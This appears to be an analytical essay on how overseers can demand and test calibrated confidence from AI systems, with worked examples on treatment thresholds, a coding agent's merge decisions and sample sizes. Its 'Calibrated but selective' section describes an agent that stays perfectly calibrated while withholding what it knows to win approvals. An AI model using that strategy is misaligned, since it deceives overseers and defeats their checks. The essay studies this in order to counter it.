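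NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, t is the risk above which doctors treat, TP is the number of treated patients who needed treatment, and FP is the number who didn't. The weight t / (1 − t) equals l / g in the threshold formula. At a threshold of 0.8 the weight is 4, so one needless treatment cancels out four useful ones. A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds, usually next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

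In Hoessly's example, the score puts every patient's risk at either 0.8 or 0.2:

| Stated risk | Men | Men's true risk | Women | Women's true risk | True risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for the 100 patients together. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a stated risk of at least 0.5, so that a needless treatment costs as much as a useful one gains. The expected number of useful treatments minus the number of needless ones is then:

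| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | −2 | 32 | 30 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | −34 | 34 | 0 |

Following the score is much better overall than either simple policy. But both the men and the women would be better off if doctors ignored the score and treated every woman and no man. That policy would get 34, compared with 30 for following the score.

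This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a swap changes the treatment of men and women alike. If the score were calibrated for each sex as well, it would match the true risks in the table, and doctors who trusted it would treat the women and not the men. The harm also depends on the threshold, since following the score is worse than a simple policy for both sexes only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

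### Which decision makers need what

Perfect calibration protects everyone who might use the numbers, which is more than any one overseer needs. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the rest, when the real chances are 0.2 and 0.8. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the real chance.

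Roth and Shi (2024) explain in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* that, for one overseer with known payoffs, average confidence only has to match the success rate within each group of cases where the overseer takes the same action. Suppose an overseer with a threshold of 0.8 accepts equal numbers of outputs at 0.85 and 0.95, but the outputs at 0.85 succeed 95% of the time and those at 0.95 succeed 85% of the time. The average confidence and the average success rate are both 0.9, so the overseer gains the expected 0.5 per output and has no reason to regret accepting them.

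A second overseer, who loses 9 from a failure, has a threshold of 0.9 and accepts only the outputs marked 0.95. This overseer also expects to gain 0.5 per accepted output, but only 85% of those outputs succeed, so the overseer loses an average of 0.5 on each (0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5). A guarantee made for one overseer may therefore be worthless to another who has a different threshold.

Zhao and colleagues propose *decision calibration*, which covers every decision-maker whose loss function belongs to a class specified in advance. It requires the average loss calculated from the predictions to equal the real average loss, for every loss function in the class and every decision rule that is best for some loss function in the class. A decision-maker covered by this guarantee who trusts the predictions then knows their average loss in advance, and would do no better by using the rule of another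 decision-maker it covers.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of confidence in the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for one kind of choice, between giving that answer and saying "I don't know". Ordinary calibration is therefore exactly what an overseer needs if they only accept or decline answers and care only whether those answers are correct. A hospital needs more than this to choose a treatment when a skin lesion could be any of seven kinds, some harmless and some malignant.

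Calibrating the full list of probabilities would cover every possible decision, but it takes exponentially many labelled cases. Zhao and colleagues show that if each decision maker has at most K actions, the number of labelled cases needed grows only polynomially in K and the number of outcomes.

In a test on a skin-lesion image classifier that was about 90% accurate, a hospital using the uncorrected predictions to decide whether to treat would generally have suffered much larger losses than those predictions implied. After the correction, actual and predicted losses almost matched. With 500 randomly generated loss functions and three possible actions, the correction also reduced this gap, but it lowered the losses themselves only slightly, so its main benefit was more accurate loss estimates rather than better decisions.

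When nobody knows who will use the numbers, aiming for a good Brier score can leave some users worse off, as *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its example, an event happens half the time. A forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.20, while one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, which is worse. Suppose a user must bet on the outcome. A bet that the event will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A user who hears 0.5 always bets that it will happen and earns an average of 0.4 per round, while a user who trusts the 0-or-1 forecasts earns 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other bounded scoring rule avoids this problem for every user.

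An alternative standard, *U-calibration*, requires low external regret for every user with bounded payoffs. Each user must do about as well by trusting the forecasts as by being told only the overall rate every time. This is like requiring a risk score to do at least as well as treating everyone or treating no one, whatever the threshold. Good calibration is enough, because when payoffs are between −1 and 1, no user's average regret can exceed four times the ECE.

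A U-calibration error of 0 gives only limited protection. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 0.25 in half the cases, where the event never happens, and 0.75 in the other half, where it always happens. The U-calibration error is 0 because nobody who relies on these forecasts does worse than they would with a constant forecast of 0.5. But an overseer with a threshold of 0.8 sends every case to review, and so misses a gain of 1 in each case where the event happens.

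Hu and Wu's own measure, *calibration decision loss*, counts that missed gain. It compares what a user earns by trusting the numbers with what the same user would earn if someone replaced each number with the real success rate behind it. The measure is the largest difference for any user with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is small, everyone can trust the numbers and do nearly as well as if they were perfectly calibrated. It is related to ECE by

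ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.1 can therefore reduce the worst-off user's payoff by anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The reduction is often near the low end because, for any one threshold, only confidence levels close to it can lead to a wrong decision. It also grows in proportion to the stakes. For the overseer who gains 1 or loses 4, payoffs span a range of 5, so this bound allows an ECE of 0.02 to reduce the payoff by up to 0.2 per output. For accept-or-review decisions, the threshold formula gives a tighter limit of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which is still a fifth of the gain of 0.5 expected at a confidence of 0.9.

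### Measuring regret from a sample

To rely on any of these guarantees, the overseer has to measure the error from a limited number of labelled cases. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure *testable* if it can be measured this way and *actionable* if a low value limits what decision makers can lose. The paper points out that ECE is actionable but in many practical cases not testable.

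Bairaktari and colleagues show why no calibration measure can be testable and also limit the swap regret of everyone who acts on the exact numbers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives confidences spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, with so many decimal places that no number ever repeats. Each number in a sample then has a single outcome, 0 or 1. With hindsight, someone whose loss is the squared error could swap each number for its outcome and reduce that loss by at least (1/3)² = 1/9 per case. Collecting more cases doesn't help, since they bring new numbers, so the perfectly calibrated system looks badly miscalibrated in every sample.

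One solution is to allow fewer swaps. Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error checks whether confidence matches the success rate over whole intervals, such as all cases between 0.6 and 0.8. If the error is low, the overseer would gain little from any correction that keeps the numbers in the same order. The guarantee is weaker if the order itself is wrong, for example if outputs marked 0.7 succeed more often than those marked 0.9. Gopalan and colleagues find that order-preserving corrections are testable in general, but that allowing every smooth correction makes the loss impossible to estimate from any fixed number of cases. Their results also support isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits the best order-preserving curve. The same curve serves every decision maker about as well as any other order-preserving curve would.

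Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the swaps but change how the overseer uses the numbers. The overseer rounds each confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 1/8, and trusts the rounded number. Many cases share each rounded number, so the success rate for each number can be measured. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses a grid that balances the rounding error against the measured loss. If the measure equals α and payoffs are between 0 and 1, anyone who rounds in the prescribed way has a swap regret of at most 4α.

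With T labelled cases, the error in estimating this measure shrinks roughly as 1/√T, which is close to the best possible rate. For ECE with well-chosen bins, the error shrinks as 1/T^(1/3). With 10,000 cases, these rates give about 0.01 and 0.05, but they leave out constants and logarithms that could easily matter at that size. In the researchers' experiments, estimates of the new measure varied the least from sample to sample in most settings. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it is both testable and actionable.

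Much of the rounding is already done when a language model states its confidence in whole percentages, so the problem is more serious for confidence computed from token probabilities. All of these measures also need labels for the event that determines the overseer's payoff. If the labels in the earlier example marked whether the answer was right instead of whether the argument was valid, the measured regret would be close to zero while the overseer lost 1.3 on every solution.

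## How should an overseer choose what to demand?

If the labels are for the wrong event, an overseer can lose money on every output and measure no regret. The event therefore has to come first, and the overseer can find it by working backwards from the decision:

1. List the possible actions and what each one gains or loses.
2. Name the event that separates a gain from a loss.
3. Fix the moment when the decision needs the number, and what the system will have seen by then.
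4. List the groups in which a good average could hide serious harm.
5. Decide who will label the outcomes.
6. Count the labels this takes, and weaken the demand if there are too few.

These steps are a synthesis, not an established standard. Published results support each of them, but the combination is new here.

### A coding agent's changes

Suppose a company uses an agent to propose changes to its software. The company can merge a change automatically, send it to a reviewer or block it. A good change is worth $100, a bad one costs $800 to find and repair once it is live, and a review costs $40. For simplicity, assume reviewers catch every bad change.

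| | Good change | Bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Merge automatically | +$100 | −$800 |
| Review | +$60 | −$40 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that a change is good. Merging is better than review when 40p > 760(1 − p), which means p above 0.95. Review is better than blocking when 60p > 40(1 − p), which means p above 0.4. The company needs a number accurate enough to place changes on the right side of these two thresholds. It gains nothing from an agent that can tell 0.6 from 0.7, since it would review the change in either case.

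It is better to count a change as good if nobody has to revert or repair it within 30 days than if it passes the company's automated tests. Passing the tests is the easiest event to ask about, since every test run supplies a label, but the company loses $800 whenever a change breaks something, whether or not a test covers it. Suppose the agent states 0.97 and is perfectly calibrated about the tests, but 8% of the changes that pass still break something. Then at most 0.97 × 0.92, or about 89%, of these changes are free of faults. Merging them seems to save $16 per change compared with review, but it actually loses at least $46. A period longer than 30 days would catch more faults but delay every label.

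Even that event leaves out rare, expensive failures such as data leaks. If one change in 10,000 leaks customer data at a cost of $1 million, the leaks add $100 to the expected cost of each change that skips review, but skipping a review saves only $40. Confirming that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labelled changes without a leak, so the company would do better to deny the agent access to the data.

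The company needs the number after the tests have run and before the merge, so it should be the chance that the change is good given that the tests passed. A forecast made before the agent started work would instead help the company decide whether to give the agent the task.

How the company asks also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models tuned as assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Agents already overrate their finished patches, so the company should present the patch as someone else's work or ask a different model.

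Some groups of changes need their own requirement, because a 5% failure rate across all merged changes could mean 1% in documentation and 20% in payment code. Errors in payment code may also cost more. If a bad change costs $8,000, the threshold for merging rises from 0.95 to 0.995.

A model can meet a limit on average but far exceed it in one group, even when there are only two groups. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) compressed eleven language models by storing their weights with fewer bits, and tested when a compressed model could replace its original. The models accepted or rejected items extracted from patients' case reports. If a compressed model favored one verdict strongly enough, its verdict stood. Otherwise, the original model decided. At most 5% of the verdicts that stood were allowed to differ from the original's. Every model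 met this limit overall, but 17.4% of OpenBioLLM-70B's rejections differed. That model rejects only about 7% of items, so the average mostly reflected its acceptances.

Then someone has to label the outcomes. Reviewers can label the changes they see, and the company can use repair records to label the merged ones, but the blocked ones go unlabeled. The company should therefore send reviewers a random sample of blocked changes. It should also send them a random sample of merged changes, because some faults won't surface within 30 days.

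Using labels that are easy to collect can change what the confidence is calibrated about. Lazem and Teahan needed no doctors to label their data, because each label recorded only whether the compressed and original models agreed. They state that a verdict the original model got wrong is still wrong even when the compressed model agrees. A company that labels its agent's changes by asking a larger model would likewise measure agreement with that model.

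### One number, several numbers or none

The simplest demand is one well-tested number for final correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense defend something close to this for published evaluations. Most benchmarks already judge whether each answer is correct, so researchers could report calibration by choosing a confidence signal and adding a column to their results. For the company, one number is easy to read and uses labels it already has. It is also good enough when the easy event and the important one rarely have different outcomes. If only 1% of the changes that passed the tests broke something, a stated 0.97 chance of passing would mean about a 0.96 chance of passing without breaking anything, which is still above the threshold. The company can check how often the outcomes differ by labelling a sample for both events.

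Others would ask for several numbers, such as the chance that the change does what the task required, that it breaks nothing else, and that it opens no security hole. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue similarly that evaluations of reasoning models should cover the whole reasoning trace, because tests of the final answer miss mistakes along the way. But each separate number needs its own labels, and together they don't determine the number the company needs for its decision. If each event has a probability of 0.97, the chance that all three happen could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.97, a range that spans the threshold. The company should ask directly for the chance that all three happen, and use the separate numbers only to help reviewers decide where to look.

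Several percentages could also confuse readers, and a hurried developer might look only at the highest. This is less of a problem here because the merging software can read the numbers and show the developer a verdict with a reason.

A third approach leaves the agent as it is and adds a separate model afterwards. The company records the agent's stated confidence, the size of the change and the files it touches, and uses them to fit a model that predicts whether the change will need repair. The company can choose which event this model predicts, regardless of what the developer trained the agent to predict.

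However, the company should expect to refit its predictor whenever it changes agents or uses the agent on a different kind of code. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gave eleven small open models two sets of multiple-choice questions and corrected their stated confidence by temperature scaling. Where that method could work at all, one correction shared by every model and question set left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.157, and a separate correction for each question set left 0.155. The error fell to 0.072 only with a separate correction for each model on each set.

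The last position is that nobody should rely on confidence where a direct check is possible. The company can run the tests instead of asking whether they will pass. If a test run costs $2 and 3% of changes would fail, skipping the tests saves $2 per change but lets through faults that cost an average of $24 per change. The usual objection to direct checks is their price, and comparing that price with the expected loss shows whether a check is worthwhile in each case. Checks are also incomplete, since 8% of the changes that passed were still bad.

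For this company, the positions are compatible. It should run every check that costs less than the losses it prevents, then use a fitted predictor to give one number for the uncertainty that remains.

### How many labels does a guarantee take?

The company wants evidence that at most 5% of the changes it merges automatically are bad. Suppose it labels n changes above the threshold and finds no bad ones. If the true rate of bad changes is r and the changes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

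(1 − r)ⁿ

The higher r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The company chooses a small probability η of being wrongly reassured, and rules out every r for which a clean record would be less likely than η. The highest rate it can't rule out solves (1 − r)ⁿ = η, so

r = 1 − η^(1/n)

Lazem and Teahan use this formula with η = 0.001. They try 50 thresholds for acceptances and 50 for rejections, so some unsafe thresholds could look safe by luck. They accept a 10% chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 and divide that chance equally among them, which gives 0.10 / (2 × 50) = 0.001.

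| Labelled cases, none with an error | Limit with one threshold (η = 0.05) | Limit with 100 thresholds (η = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 82.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| 91 | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 135 | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Two rows come from the study itself. The data for setting thresholds contained only four rejections by the compressed BioMistral-7B and 91 by OpenBioLLM-70B. Even if the original models had agreed with every one, the lowest limits on the disagreement rate that Lazem and Teahan could have certified were 82.2% and 7.3%. Both are above 5%, so their method sends every rejection by these two models to the original. A third model, MMed-Llama-3.1-70B, had enough rejections to certify a limit of 4.7%, but the original disagreed with too many of them, and the lowest limit reached was 8.4%. More labels alone would probably not have brought the limit down to 5%.

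If the company fixes its threshold in advance, it needs at least 59 labelled changes to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence, and all 59 must be good. With one bad change it needs 93, and with two it needs 124. An agent that meets the limit may still fail this test. If 3% of its changes above the threshold are bad, 59 in a row will be good only about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of certifying this agent, the company needs roughly 600 labels.

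The labels also have to be nearly independent. Ten changes that repeat one mistaken assumption are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. For the same reason, the strictest version of Lazem and Teahan's method uses only one decision per patient.

Each protected group needs its own labels. To certify ten groups while keeping the total chance of false reassurance at 5%, the company has to use η = 0.005 for each, which requires 104 good changes in a row from each group, or 1,040 in total instead of 59. If the agent proposes only 20 payment changes a month, labelling 104 takes more than five months, and the company may have replaced the agent by then. After one month without an error, the lowest rate it could certify for payment code would be 14%, even if it tested no other group.

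With so few labels, the company could combine payment code with similar code, accept a weaker limit, or keep reviewing every payment change. I expect the last option to take little work because payment changes are rare, and each review also adds a label.

The same approach answers the objection that labels are expensive. If the company starts by reviewing every change, it gets its first labels from reviews it was already paying for.

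### What recalibration cannot improve

Correcting the agent's confidence is often easier than showing that it is reliable enough to act on. Shen tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on grade-school science questions and questions about common misconceptions. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 labelled questions to correct the confidence and to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was reliably below a limit.

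Platt scaling corrected the smallest Qwen model's confidence much better than temperature scaling did. The model was right on only 22.4% of the misconception questions but nearly always stated high confidence. Temperature scaling only rescales the log-odds, so it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, and it left the model's ECE at 0.283. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, and it lowered the ECE to 0.060.

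Yet good calibration rarely led to a certificate. Only three of the 22 combinations qualified with an error limit of 20%, and none did with a limit of 10%.

One reason is that these corrections don't change the order of the answers. If a correction turns every 0.95 into 0.7 and every 0.9 into 0.6, the first group still ranks above the second. A model that answers only a given share of questions, chosen by confidence, therefore answers the same ones as before and makes the same errors. Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction can change the AUROC or the trade-off between the share of questions answered and the error rate. Gemma3-12B was right on 89.2% of the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.509, so keeping only its most confident answers would hardly have reduced its error rate.

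Another reason is the small number of labels. Shen's method would let a model that uses 20 different confidence levels answer every question under a 20% error limit only if it made at most 24 errors on the 200 labelled questions. Under a 10% limit, it could make at most eight. The best model got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong, which would be about 16 in 200. Its real error rate was probably below 10%, but 200 labels weren't enough to establish that. A refused certificate therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

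Where a certificate was possible, it could be useful. Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of the misconception questions wrong. With its certified threshold, it answered 43.6% of them and got 14.2% of those wrong. But thresholds didn't carry over between question sets. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit before recalibration, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

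Shen's proof covers only corrections based on the stated confidence alone. A predictor that also takes into account which files changed can rank a payment change with a stated confidence of 0.96 below a documentation change with 0.93. This ability to reorder changes is the main advantage of fitting a separate predictor over recalibrating the agent.

### Calibrated but selective

The errors in the system's confidence discussed so far have been accidental. A forecaster with its own aims could be perfectly calibrated and still withhold what it knows. The aims could also be someone else's. For example, a vendor who earns a fee for every approved proposal has a reason to train a system that wins approvals.

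Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and knows which 30 are good. The overseer approves any proposal with a stated confidence of at least 0.5, gaining 1 if it is good and losing 1 if it is bad. The agent could state 1 for the good proposals and 0 for the rest. It could also state 0.5 for the 30 good proposals and 30 of the bad ones, and 0 for the other 40. Half of the proposals marked 0.5 are good, so these numbers are perfectly calibrated too.

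| What the agent states | Approved | Overseer's net gain | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for good proposals, 0 for bad ones | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for 60 proposals, 0 for 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 for every proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Selective disclosure doubles the approvals and reduces the overseer's gain to zero. The overseer has no swap regret, because rejecting everything marked 0.5 would also gain nothing. The agent can get at most 60 approvals while staying calibrated, because at least half of the approved proposals must be good and only 30 good ones exist. In general, if a share b of proposals is good and the overseer approves at t, the agent can get at most a share b / t approved. A higher threshold therefore lets the agent get fewer bad proposals approved. At 0.95, the same agent could get only 31 approvals.

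The example is a case of Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages and works out what each message implies. In *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025), the receiver instead takes each forecast at face value, and the forecaster has to keep its calibration error within a set limit.

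Feng and Tang work out the best forecasts for a forecaster that cares only about which action the receiver takes. When the budget limits standard ECE, these forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and calibrated in between. In the example, an ECE budget of 0.05 would let the agent state 0.5 for 70 proposals instead of 60. The overseer would then approve 30 good proposals and 40 bad ones, for a net loss of 10. But Feng and Tang also construct a case in which the receiver does better when the forecaster is allowed to be slightly miscalibrated.

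Their forecaster knows the true probabilities, whereas the one that Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* has to learn from past data. Its forecasts only have to be right on average across the cases in which a receiver takes a given action. Tang and colleagues prove that receivers who trust such forecasts have almost no swap regret, and they give an algorithm that finds nearly the best forecasts for the sender among those that are right on average in this way. The sender's aims may be benign, as when a power company forecasts strain on the grid to encourage people to save electricity. But a receiver's low regret doesn't show that the sender has told them all it knows.

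An overseer therefore has to demand numbers that are informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score separates all three agents in the table, while the overseer's net gain on labelled cases separates only the first from the last two. Calibration within groups helps if the overseer can name a feature that distinguishes the padding from the good proposals. For example, if the 30 bad proposals marked 0.5 all came without tests, requiring calibration on proposals without tests would rule out the agent's strategy.

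An agent may score poorly because it doesn't know which proposals are good, so a poor score doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. The overseer can check this by giving the same information to a second predictor, built by someone who isn't paid for approvals. If that predictor can separate the 60 proposals into better and worse ones, the agent had enough information to do so too.

The coding company could now demand that, among changes that pass the tests and receive a stated confidence of at least 0.95, at most 5% need repair within 30 days. It must have 95% confidence in that limit. Payment changes go to review until there are enough labels to show that they meet a separate limit. On labelled changes, using the stated confidence must also earn the company at least as much as using a simple predictor built by someone else.

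### What developers ask of their own models

Developers' published rules are much less specific. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

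That description is closest to faithful confidence, which doesn't guarantee calibration. The description also doesn't specify whether the uncertainty is about the final answer, the reasoning or the consequences of an action.

Users can also switch off some of the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version moves the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level to one that users can explicitly override. A company that wants its coding agent to report side effects should check that its own instructions don't switch off this rule.

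Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Whether overseers demand a virtue such as honesty or adherence to a rule, they must choose an event, a set of cases and a moment before they can test whether a model's stated 90% confidence is accurate.

Published rules also describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure compliance. But a model could express uncertainty whenever the rules call for it and still be right on only half of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

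Calibration results would be more useful to an overseer, and OpenAI has published some before. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the GPT-4 technical report described how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration, but that later releases did not report this.
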